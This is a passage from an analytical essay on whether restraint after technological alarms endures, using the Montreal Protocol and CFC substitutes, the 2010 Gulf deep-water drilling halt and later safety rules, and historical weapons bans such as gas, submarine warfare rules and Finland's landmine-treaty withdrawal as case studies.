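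The study counts patents and scientific articles about particular molecules. It compares CFC substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but nothing to do with ozone, to account for any general rise in chemical patenting (Dugoua 2021, an earlier version). After 1987, research and patenting on the substitutes increased substantially relative to the other molecules.

The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of the alarm that led to it. The ozone hole might have led companies to expect national bans even without an international agreement. Companies that saw the treaty coming may also have begun work on substitutes before 1987, and comparing the years before and after the signing would then understate the effect of regulation. In both cases, companies were responding to restrictions they expected governments to impose.

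DuPont looked for alternatives to CFCs in the 1970s, when American regulators seemed likely to extend the ban on CFCs in sprays to other uses. It largely stopped in the early 1980s, when that threat receded, and resumed in 1986. That year it said replacements could be ready in about five years if the market or regulators gave it a reason to make them. Chemists had known some of the molecules for decades, but the replacements still lacked factories, toxicity tests and customers. No company would pay to build the factories and run the tests while CFCs were cheap and legal.

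The Montreal Protocol controls the use of methyl bromide in fields but exempts the fumigation of traded goods against pests. Use in fields almost disappeared in rich countries. The exempt use, which has no phase-out deadline, has been relatively stable for more than two decades, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the official review of the science. Part of the reason may be that methyl bromide is harder to replace in cargo fumigation, since importing countries often require it by name.

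If restraint creates substitutes, expectations about how long it will last can be self-fulfilling. In the model introduced at the start, felt danger begins at 100 and fades at a rate of 0.10 a year, and the cost of restraint is 50. If the cost stays flat, restraint ends after about seven years. Suppose a company needs five years to bring a substitute to market and four more years of sales to recover its investment. If it expects restraint to end after seven years, it will not invest. Without the substitute, the cost stays flat and restraint ends as the company expected.

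But if companies expect restraint to last, they invest in a replacement. When it arrives after five years, felt danger is still about 61, above the cost of 50. If the replacement then improves so that the cost falls by 10 percent a year, as fast as felt danger fades, restraint never ends. The danger and the starting cost are the same in both cases, so the different outcome comes from what companies expect. A binding treaty with a published timetable is a good way to create that expectation.

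Regulation cannot produce a substitute for everything, though, and governments chose what to regulate partly by what they thought industry could replace. In 1987 they required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs, and they agreed to a full phase-out once replacements looked likely. The early limits encouraged research into substitutes, and the results made stricter limits affordable.

The replacements have themselves had to be replaced. The first generation, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still damaged ozone, though less. The next, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), hardly affect ozone but include powerful greenhouse gases. Governments added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, and their world production peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). By then companies were selling another generation of refrigerants.

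### Illegal CFC-11 and the chemicals the treaty left out

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, once the standard gas for making insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was making it secretly. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam manufacturers in China who openly described using CFC-11. They said it was cheaper than the legal alternative and made better foam.

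That alternative was an HCFC, and China had frozen its use of HCFCs in 2013 as the treaty required. The freeze probably made the substitute scarcer and more expensive while the danger to the ozone layer stayed the same. This makes it a nearly ideal test of the claim, and restraint did weaken, though only among firms that broke the law. The timing suggests the claim is right but doesn't prove it, because nobody has published the illegal producers' accounts.

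NOAA reports that China inspected factories and closed illegal production sites after scientists detected the violation, and that global emissions dropped to about 45,000 tonnes in both 2019 and 2020. This suggests that most of the unexpected emissions had stopped. Falling emissions from eastern China account for roughly 60 percent of the decline, plus or minus 30 percentage points.

The damage depends on whether the CFC-11 went into foam, which leaks the gas slowly for decades. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, a 2019 modelling study, found that the emissions had had very little effect by then, but would delay recovery by about two years if the gas had gone into foam. NOAA later put the delay at up to three years over the poles and about one year globally.

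Cheap substitutes did not remove the temptation to cheat, so the treaty also depended on detecting violations. Gaps remain, and at the November 2026 meeting members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

A larger problem now is that the treaty never restricted the production of ozone-destroying chemicals for use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that production would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that emissions are much higher. Feedstock emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

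Restraint on the controlled uses has lasted almost 40 years. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Chlorine entering the stratosphere fell only 11.5 percent from its 1993 peak to 2020 because CFCs last so long in the air. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 across most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

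A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite monitoring began in 1979. Scientists attribute its size mainly to unusually strong polar winds.

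## Deep-water drilling after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill

Chemical companies could replace CFCs within about a decade, but in 2010 nothing could replace oil that quickly, because nearly all cars, trucks, ships and planes ran on it. If the length of restraint depends on the economic cost of going without a technology, a halt on drilling should have been short even after a grave accident. The American halt on deep-water drilling that year lasted less than five months, while most of the safety rules that followed are still in force. But the government set an end date for the halt from the beginning, so its short duration alone does not show that restraint weakened.

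### From the explosion to the end of the halt

On April 20, 2010, the rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling BP's Macondo well off Louisiana when oil and gas surged up the well and exploded. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well, failed. The accident killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil, according to The New York Times' *White House Lifts Ban on Deepwater Drilling* (2010).

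In late May, with oil still flowing, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling in deep water. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which had financial interests in deep-water drilling, sued. On June 22 Judge Martin Feldman blocked the order, and on July 8 an appeals court refused to reinstate it while the government appealed. One of the appeals court's reasons, quoted in OilfieldWiki's *2010 United States deepwater drilling moratorium*, was that the government had not shown "any likelihood that drilling activities will be resumed pending appeal." Salazar had already promised a new order, and the threat of another halt could stop drilling even while the first had no legal force, because few companies would start an expensive well that the government might soon interrupt.

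The new order came on July 12 and covered rigs by the type of blowout preventer they used, not by water depth as the first order had. Like the first, it could last until November 30, but Salazar could end it sooner if he judged drilling safe. Producing wells and shallow-water drilling could continue (Interior Department's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010)). Salazar maintained that the law did not require him to weigh economic harm against the threat, according to Resilience's *This is now* (2010).

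BP capped the well on July 15, 2010, and permanently sealed it on September 19. Michael Bromwich, who ran the offshore regulator, had until October 31 to report on whether deep-water drilling could resume. He reported on October 1 and recommended lifting the moratorium completely. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar lifted it on October 12, about seven weeks before it was due to expire.

Drilling did not restart as soon as the official halt ended, because companies first had to meet new conditions. On February 28, 2011, the regulator approved the first deep-water well of the kind the halt had covered. The halt on new wells therefore lasted about nine months in practice, twice as long as the official one.

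### What the halt cost

The drilling halt cost much less than giving up the Gulf's oil would have, because existing wells kept producing. American utilities made a similar choice after Three Mile Island, when they cancelled many planned reactors but kept most of their existing ones.

Production still fell, because old wells decline and companies were not drilling enough new ones. Federal waters in the Gulf produced about 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 and about 1.3 million in 2011 and 2012, and output did not pass its 2010 level until 2016. The drop of roughly 250,000 barrels a day equaled a little over 1 percent of American consumption. The halt probably did not cause all of it, because the new permit conditions also slowed drilling.

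Oil had no cheap replacement, but refineries could replace the missing Gulf barrels by buying abroad at the world price, which such a small loss could hardly move. The unpumped oil also stayed in the ground for later. If a company discounts future income at 7 percent a year, a six-month delay reduces the value of a well by only about 3 percent, though the company may also have to pay for an idle rig. A short halt was therefore fairly cheap for the country as a whole, but the workers and suppliers who lived off drilling had no good substitute for it.

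Forecasts at the time focused on those people. *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010), published by the Institute for Energy Research, a group that campaigns against energy regulation, predicted billions of dollars in additional lost economic activity in the Gulf. Federal officials expected up to 8,000 to 12,000 fewer jobs there, most of which would return when drilling resumed. They also noted that such forecasts, including their own, were flawed because they compared the halt with normal drilling, when safety concerns after the spill would almost certainly have slowed drilling anyway.

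Aldy (2014), in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, found that despite some job losses, employment and wages rose on balance in Louisiana's coastal parishes, particularly those most dependent on oil. The net job losses were on Florida's Gulf coast, especially south of the Panhandle, where hotels and airports also had less business.

Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the halt and the response, so the results do not show that the halt itself created jobs. BP's spending on boats and workers for the clean-up, the country's largest up to then, probably hid job losses on the rigs. Clean-up jobs for other people did not help rig workers who had been laid off. But the study is good evidence that the halt did not cause the regional collapse that many people feared.

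### The pressure to resume drilling

People in the Gulf demanded an end to the drilling halt because of the losses they expected, before anyone could measure the actual losses. The New York Times reported that the halt had angered communities that relied on drilling for jobs and income. Some of the same communities had suffered most from the spill. Daly (2010) reported in *Ban lifted; uncertainties still face Gulf* that a resident of Grand Isle, a Louisiana island where oil had come ashore, opposed the halt.

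That combination makes sense in a region that depends on both fishing and oil. The spill had already closed fisheries, so the halt to drilling threatened the other main source of income when families needed it most. A disaster can therefore raise the cost of restraint for its own victims. Many of the people in Louisiana who faced the danger also earned their living from oil, whereas in Japan after Fukushima, people living near reactors bore the risk while most of the benefit went to households elsewhere.

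Salazar lifted the halt in October, less than a month before midterm elections in which Democrats faced criticism for it, among other things, and while a federal judge was weighing another attempt to overturn it, according to an Associated Press report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2010). The approaching elections gave the government a political reason to end the halt early. Whether it also had a good reason depends on how much of what Salazar wanted from the halt was in place when he ended it.

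### Justified lifting or erosion

In July, Salazar had given three purposes for the halt besides allowing time for safety reforms. His October 12 memorandum, the Interior Department's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, describes the progress made by then.

| Purpose in July | Position in October |
|---|---|
| Companies show that they can respond to another spill | With the well sealed, more ships and equipment were available |
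| Equipment for containing a blowout becomes easier to obtain | BP had agreed to share its equipment; major oil companies had promised $1 billion for a new system |
| Investigators collect and analyse evidence on the causes | Investigations were still under way |

The first purpose was largely achieved, though mainly because one emergency had ended. The second was only partly achieved, and Salazar admitted that government and industry had more work to do on containment. But before the regulator could approve a well, the operator had to show binding commitments that containment equipment would be available promptly, and its chief executive had to certify that the company complied with the new safety rules. The long wait for the first permit suggests that these conditions did restrain drilling.

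The third purpose is the weakest part of the case for lifting the moratorium. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the decision premature in *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) because nobody yet knew what had caused the disaster. Salazar's own memorandum refers to "suspected root causes". The rules issued on September 30 set new standards for well design, drilling fluids and blowout preventers to address those suspected causes, but Salazar left some improvements, such as backup cutting blades and remote activation, for later.

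Even if the moratorium had lasted until November 30, as first intended, it would have ended before the presidential commission on the spill published its report in January 2011. The original plan already accepted that drilling might resume before investigators had finished. At most, restraint eroded by the seven weeks that Salazar cut from the schedule, and this made little difference because the regulator approved no new wells of this kind during that time.

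Lifting the halt was therefore mostly justified. The danger had fallen, although not as far as a cautious regulator might have wanted, and a safety rule now provided some of the protection that the halt had provided.

Cost may still have influenced the government's choice of a six-month halt. The government set that limit before it knew what had caused the accident or how long a remedy would take. If deep-water drilling had been worth little, the government could have waited for the investigators without setting an end date. This fits the general idea that governments keep expensive restraint short, but it would mean that cost shortened the halt when Salazar designed it, rather than gradually weakening it afterwards.

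### The rules that outlasted the halt

In 2010 and 2011 the government also split the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, into three offices. Since 1982 this single agency had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and policed safety. One of the new offices, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), took over inspections and safety rules.

BSEE did not issue the main safety rule, the Well Control Rule, until April 2016, six years after the accident. The rule brought BSEE's requirements for controlling wells into one place. It also tightened standards for blowout preventers, well design and cementing, and required real-time monitoring of wells, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*.

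The oil industry soon won changes to the rule. BSEE proposed relaxing it in 2018, and *Rollback*, by the government watchdog group POGO, noted that some provisions might change before they had taken effect. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, said the changes would improve safety. BSEE finished the revision in May 2019, by which time it had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers from the original rule.

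The 2019 relaxation of the rule was closer to erosion than to justified lifting. BSEE argued that equipment and methods had improved and that some requirements were an unnecessary burden. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the agency had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule. In 2023, under a different president, the Interior Department, which oversees BSEE, said the revision had "weakened certain safety provisions". BSEE restored some of them in a new rule that year, drawing partly on records of blowout preventer incidents since 2016.

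Even so, the 2019 revision left most of the 2016 rule unchanged. The latest proposal is much smaller. In February 2025 a new Interior Secretary told officials to plan how to suspend, revise or rescind a list of rules that included the 2023 one. A year later they proposed only "narrowly focused revisions" (Federal Register, 2026). Companies would have 120 days to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer, up from 90, and would send the government less paperwork about failures and the outside experts who certify equipment. BSEE expects this to save the whole industry about $434,000 over ten years, or roughly $43,000 a year.

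The government partly reversed the separation of the agencies on July 10, 2026, when it merged BSEE with the leasing agency to form the Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, gives two reasons for the merger: the divided structure duplicated management and support staff, and reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed companies' mistakes, not the way the old agency was organised. The order keeps all existing safety regulations in force and leaves revenue collection with a separate office.

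Critics answer that the old agency's conflict of interest went beyond revenue. According to NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, an independent commission had found it dangerous for one agency to handle both leasing and safety. Former investigators have also warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The order offers no evidence that the conflict between leasing and safety has disappeared, so the merger looks like an erosion of restraint. It is still unknown whether the merger will make drilling more dangerous.

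| Measure | Start | Outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on deep-water drilling | May 2010 | Lifted in October 2010 | Under 5 months |
| Separate safety agency | 2011 | Merged with the leasing agency in July 2026 | About 15 years |
| Well Control Rule | April 2016 | Relaxed in 2019, partly restored in 2023, mostly still in force | Over 10 years so far |
| Updated rules on spill response | Work began soon after 2011 | Stalled as of May 2026 | Never took effect |

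### Why the rules lasted longer

One explanation is cost. A halt stops all income from new wells, while a rule only reduces it. Once a company has bought better equipment and trained its crews, it also gains little if the requirement is repealed.

Another explanation for the difference is legal. The halt would have ended on November 30 unless the government renewed it, whereas a safety rule stays in force until the government changes it. Changing a rule means publishing a proposal, inviting comments and often defending the result in court. The halt and the rule would therefore probably have lasted for different lengths of time even if they had cost the same, so we cannot tell from the Gulf case how much of the difference was due to cost.

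The timing of the changes also fits changes of president better than changes in fuel prices. The government set out to loosen the rules after presidents changed in 2017 and 2025, and to tighten them after the change in 2021. The 2026 proposal appeared before the Hormuz crisis raised energy prices. In August 2026, after prices had risen, the government proposed loosening rules on exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). The crisis may have strengthened the argument for these changes, but the government's policy of removing burdens on energy producers dated from January 2025.

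Safety rules can also weaken without anyone repealing them, as the 1,700 waivers suggest. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, a November 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that the rules on companies' spill-response plans still date from 1997. BSEE began trying to update them soon after it was created, but its proposal to include the lessons of Deepwater Horizon has stalled. The agency has also carried out fewer exercises and equipment checks each year since 2019, and it met its target for the most valuable unannounced exercises only once in seven years. Officials cited staff shortages, different priorities and fewer plans to oversee. Having fewer plans may justify some of the decline, but staff shortages do not reduce the risk of a spill.

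## Weapons bans and military usefulness

The value of a weapon depends on what the enemy has, whereas an oil well is worth roughly the same to its owner whether or not other countries are drilling. A country that gives up a weapon may lose nothing if its rivals do the same, but it may lose a war if they don't.

### Why the cost of restraint depends on rivals

Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. A country gains 10 if only it has the weapon and loses 10 if only its rival does. Building the weapon costs 2. If both build it, their advantages cancel out. The numbers are invented, and the table shows the result for one country.

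| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Country builds | 8 | −2 |

If the country can't influence the rival's decision, holding back lowers its payoff by 8 in either column. But if the rival will copy whatever the country does, the payoff is 0 if both hold back and −2 if neither does, so holding back leaves the country 2 better off. Fear of retaliation can therefore make restraint a small sacrifice, because neither side can expect to be the only one with the weapon for long.

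Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, draw lessons for military AI from past weapons bans and conclude that reciprocity matters more than a treaty's legal status. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare."

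Military value is also harder to measure than commercial value. Natural gas has a published price, but armies mostly learn how useful a weapon is by fighting with it. Governments have to decide in peacetime whether to restrict a weapon, using guesses about a future war, so their decisions depend more on how useful they believe it is than on its actual usefulness.

### Chemical weapons

In 1899 European governments agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, released chlorine from canisters and let the wind carry it to the enemy's trenches. Lamberth and Scharre point out that this was technically legal, because the agreement covered only projectiles. Germany was looking for a weapon that would win the war, and nobody yet knew how well gas would work.

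Gas did not win the war. Both sides soon issued masks, and a change of wind could blow the gas back over the troops who had released it. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, judges that gas could do little more than harass or briefly delay prepared troops. Armies could also attack dug-in soldiers with portable incendiary weapons, and Watts considers gas far inferior to these. Such weapons burn people horribly but remain legal against enemy troops.

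The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if any country failed to comply. This made the protocol largely a promise not to use gas first. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe had large stocks but did not use them on any scale against one another.

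States did use gas against countries that could not retaliate. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. In the 1980s Iraq used it against Iranian troops, many of them poorly protected, and against Kurdish civilians.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession as well. Syria had not yet joined in August 2013, when its forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The attack killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American government's count. After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the convention and handed over its declared stocks. International investigators later found that government forces had used sarin again in 2017, and chlorine in several other attacks.

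Gas was useful to the Syrian government for reasons that did not apply in the trenches of 1918. Civilians had no masks, and the rebels had no gas of their own. Sarin and chlorine are also heavier than air, so they sink into the basements where people shelter from bombs, which makes ordinary explosives an imperfect substitute. Gas is therefore not very useful between armies that both have masks and gas, but it is useful against people who have neither, and countries have mostly broken the ban in wars against such people.

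### Limits on submarine warfare

The old rules of naval war required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it, and bring the people on board to safety before sinking it. A surface ship could do this fairly easily. A submarine had to surface, where even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it, and it had no room for prisoners. Germany tried to follow the rules early in the First World War but abandoned them in 1917. Its submarines then sank ships so quickly that British leaders feared food shortages.

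Everyone who negotiated limits on submarines after the First World War knew how effective they were. Countries' positions closely followed what they stood to gain or lose. Britain had the most to fear from submarines because it depended on imports and had a large surface fleet. At the 1930 naval conference it argued for banning them completely, but other countries refused, Japan most firmly. The conference settled for restating the old rules, and a 1936 agreement repeated them.

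The public strongly favoured limits on submarines. Watts relates that the American delegation to the earlier Washington conference of 1922 received 400,000 letters and telegrams calling for them and 4,000 against. But the delegates could already see that the proposed rules were impractical, and the draft treaty never came into force.

The 1936 agreement won wider support, but it failed as soon as war began. A German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the war in 1939. Within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor, the United States, which had helped lead the negotiations, ordered its submarines to attack Japanese merchant ships without warning. According to Watts, no major naval power kept to the rules. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken them, but it imprisoned him only for other crimes.

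Reciprocity could not sustain these rules because Britain and Germany had such different things to lose. Britain would have gained a great deal if both countries had spared merchant ships. Germany would have given up its best means of cutting off British supplies and gained much less, since the British surface fleet could blockade it without using submarines. Mutual restraint works in the invented example above because both countries are equally exposed.

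The form of the agreement may also have contributed to its failure. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans usually hold better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, partly because everyone can see when someone breaks a complete ban. But a complete ban probably would not have done better here, because Britain asked for one and could not get it, for the same reason that the weaker rules failed.

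### The landmine treaty and the withdrawals

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or near them, whether that person is a soldier or a child, and they can stay dangerous for decades after a war. Over two days in December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that banned their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. The United States, Russia and China, which had invested heavily in mines, did not join.

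Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any NATO country, joined the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention only in 2012. By 2015 it had destroyed well over a million mines, according to the convention's website. It also bought substitutes, which Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026) lists as modernised anti-tank mines, charges that fire fragments in one direction, night-vision equipment, drones and rocket launchers.

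Russia's neighbours saw a greater military threat after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Finland's armed forces began to reconsider mines in the summer of 2024 because of lessons from Ukraine and the strained security situation, the defence ministry told AFP. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, citing the increased military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus. The Finnish government began preparing to leave on April 1, after a report by its armed forces (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *Government proposal on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention submitted to Parliament*, 2025). Parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18 (Opanasenko, *Finland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*).

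The treaty requires six months' notice, and all five countries left within two months of one another.

| Country | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

*Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, attributes the withdrawal to the country's defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment" and adds that Finland still supports the treaty's humanitarian aims. Reuters reports that all five countries that left the treaty did so over concerns about the Russian threat.

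Nobody argued that mines had become less dangerous to civilians. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites a count of at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020. According to the Finnish think tank SaferGlobe (2025), newer mines that soldiers can switch off remotely seem very close to explosives that are already legal, so Finland could have bought them without leaving the treaty. SpaceWar reports that the army instead wants simple, cheap mines that Finnish companies can make even in wartime. The withdrawals therefore eroded restraint, although the governments may have been right that restraint had come to require too great a sacrifice.

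If the chance of war in a given year is p, and mines would reduce Finland's losses in a war by L more than the substitutes would, then restraint raises Finland's expected losses by about p × L a year. Both p and L seemed higher after 2022. Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2023, which suggested that mines still worked against a modern army.

The best evidence on Finland's reasons is *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a November 2026 study by FOI, Sweden's defence research agency. It lists political changes in Finland and the United States, along with Finland's economy and population, but gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. Finland's armed forces want mines in addition to the substitutes the country bought, which had not failed and which they still consider vital.

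Mines are also cheap. The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026) reports that Finland plans to buy a million of them for about €100 million by 2028. That is about €100 each, the same price that Postimees' *Anti-personnel landmines in Estonia* gave for simple mines in 2024. Postimees suggested that countries near Russia were looking for cheaper ways to deter it because they had spent too little on defence. It also noted that Lithuania had faced almost no diplomatic consequences for its decision that year to leave the ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs.

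Opponents doubted that the mines were even this useful. Foreign experts consulted by SaferGlobe generally thought that anti-personnel mines would slow an enemy only to a limited extent. Amnesty International's *Finland* (2025) warned that the decision would "inevitably put civilian lives at risk." Neither objection persuaded many members of parliament.

The Finnish case comes close to the test proposed at the start, in which restraint means giving up more while the known danger stays the same. Finland did abandon restraint, but slowly. Its review came more than two years after the invasion, and its withdrawal took effect almost four years after the invasion. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the treaty. Mines may be worth less there because the border is short and remote, but Norway had also hosted the talks that produced the treaty and been one of its strongest supporters.

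Ukraine, also a member, says it has suspended the treaty while the war lasts. Global Rift reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. A country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends, so Russia's other neighbours had a reason to leave while they were still at peace. For most members the threat had hardly changed, and 162 states still belonged in early February 2026.

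### Usefulness, taboo and inspection

The most common explanation for these results is military usefulness. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", meaning the suffering, indiscriminate killing or instability it causes, and that military value matters more. Their main example is that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, yet governments have banned gas and the nuclear powers have kept their bombs.

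Watts lists six properties that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate: how effective it is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat the wounds it causes, whether it threatens existing powers, and how notorious it is. Effectiveness includes reaching enemies that nothing else can, as submarines did. Scharre and Lamberth also discuss the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who finds that countries resist banning a weapon when they have no substitute that achieves the same goal.

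Substitutes may also explain why many countries gave up on nuclear weapons. Matthijs Maas notes in Verfassungsblog that governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Several of those countries, such as Sweden and South Korea, could rely to some degree on American protection, an imperfect but much cheaper substitute for their own weapons.

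Other scholars put more weight on moral taboo. The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that gas was neither uniquely cruel nor uniquely useless. Diplomats had singled it out in 1899, before anyone had used it on a large scale, and over time governments came to see not using it as part of being civilised. Nina Tannenwald made a similar case in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or in the 1991 Gulf War, although neither enemy could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald found evidence that American leaders came to regard using the bomb as unthinkable.

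Defenders of the usefulness explanation can reply that nuclear weapons would have achieved little in a jungle war and might have drawn in the Soviet Union or China. The taboo also covers only the use of nuclear weapons, and the countries that have them still spend heavily on keeping them. Submarines are a harder case for the taboo explanation, since letters from the public favoured limits by a hundred to one but made no difference once war began. A taboo probably makes a government that uses a weapon more likely to lose allies and face foreign threats, but Syria's government went on using gas despite some of these consequences.

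Weapons bans also depend on whether countries can tell if others are cheating. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. The second matters because inspectors who look at a widely used technology may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Agreements are hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because countries then need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but allowing them would risk exposing too many other secrets.

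The history of long-range missiles supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument, because the missiles stayed as useful while they became easier to identify. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets kept their missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Better spy satellites and the growing balance between the two arsenals also helped, but Vaynman and Volpe find that missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart.

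This theory explains which treaties countries can write better than it explains which ones last. The submarine rules collapsed even though it is easy to detect, without inspectors, that a submarine has sunk a merchant ship without warning. The landmine treaty requires countries to report on destroying their stocks but has no formal inspections, and most members have kept to it. Civilian uses do complicate the ban on chemical weapons. Syria gave up its declared sarin but could not be expected to give up chlorine, which it needed to treat drinking water. Biological weapons are harder still, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs, as War on the Rocks points out.

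### Whether anyone knew beforehand

As with the bans on human cloning, the usefulness explanation is circular if the only evidence that a weapon was useless is that countries gave it up. Maas warns that historians often misread restraint this way, assuming that a government that thought a weapon could work would have raced to build it. Campaigners add to the problem because, as Watts observes, they now publish detailed studies of how little a weapon achieves, having learned that such claims help to win a ban.

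The table tests the explanation against what governments and armies believed before anyone knew whether each agreement would hold.

| Agreement | Evidence from beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 declaration on gas shells | Almost none, since few armies had gas | Germany found a way around it in 1915 |
| 1925 Geneva Protocol | Gas had not decided the war, but armies still feared it and prepared to use it | Mostly held between countries that could retaliate |
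| 1936 submarine rules | Submarines had nearly cut off Britain's supplies in 1917 | Collapsed when war began |
| 1995 ban on blinding lasers | No army had used them in combat | Has held so far |
| Finland's entry to the landmine treaty, 2012 | Finns widely believed their defence depended on mines | Finland left in 2026 |

The submarine case passes this test easily, because the evidence that submarines were valuable predated the agreement and delegates could have used it to predict the outcome. The laser case provides almost no evidence about usefulness, because nobody has seen how blinding lasers would perform in a war.

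Gas is the most doubtful case. Armies stockpiled it in the 1930s, and Britain gave gas masks to tens of millions of civilians, which they would not have done if they had thought gas useless. During the Second World War, Germany made thousands of tonnes of nerve agents, which its enemies did not have, but did not use them, apparently because it believed the Allies had them too. Usefulness alone therefore cannot explain why the ban held in that war. Fear of retaliation explains more of it, and also explains why gas was used against people who could not retaliate.

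Finland's decision to join the landmine treaty looks like a clear counterexample to the claim that countries rarely give up a weapon when they believe they have much to lose and their main rival has promised nothing. Majamaa (2017), in *A Small Sacrifice for Security*, finds that Finland joined despite an overwhelming belief that its defence relied on mines, and although Russia refused to join. In Majamaa's view, Finland thought its security also depended on a strong and cohesive international community.

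The claim could still hold if Finns thought mines essential in a war but considered war unlikely, so that giving them up mattered little in any given year. That is plausible, but inferring it from Finland's decision to join the ban would be circular. Finland's policy on cluster munitions is better evidence, because the country made the opposite choice about a similar weapon in the same period. The government reviewed the cluster munitions ban every year from 2009 and never recommended joining. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, officials named the cost of replacing the weapons as an obstacle. Finland faced the same neighbour and accepted the humanitarian argument in both cases, but it gave up only mines, which it was prepared to pay to replace.

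## What the cases show together

The table compares eleven cases from the history of nuclear power, petrol, refrigerants, oil and weapons. The last column shows whether each case fits the original claim, which is about what society as a whole loses by doing without a technology. "Yes" means that restraint lasted where this loss was small, or ended where it was large.

| Case and alarm | Best substitute at the time | Who bore the cost | Restraint and how long it lasted | Why it ended | Fits? |
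|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New American reactors; Three Mile Island, 1979 | Gas, coal or building nothing | People breathing polluted air | No new construction permits for 33 years | A few utilities wanted reactors again | Yes |
| Italian reactors; Chernobyl, 1986 | Imported fuel | Electricity customers | All four plants closed by 1990 | Still in force | Partly |
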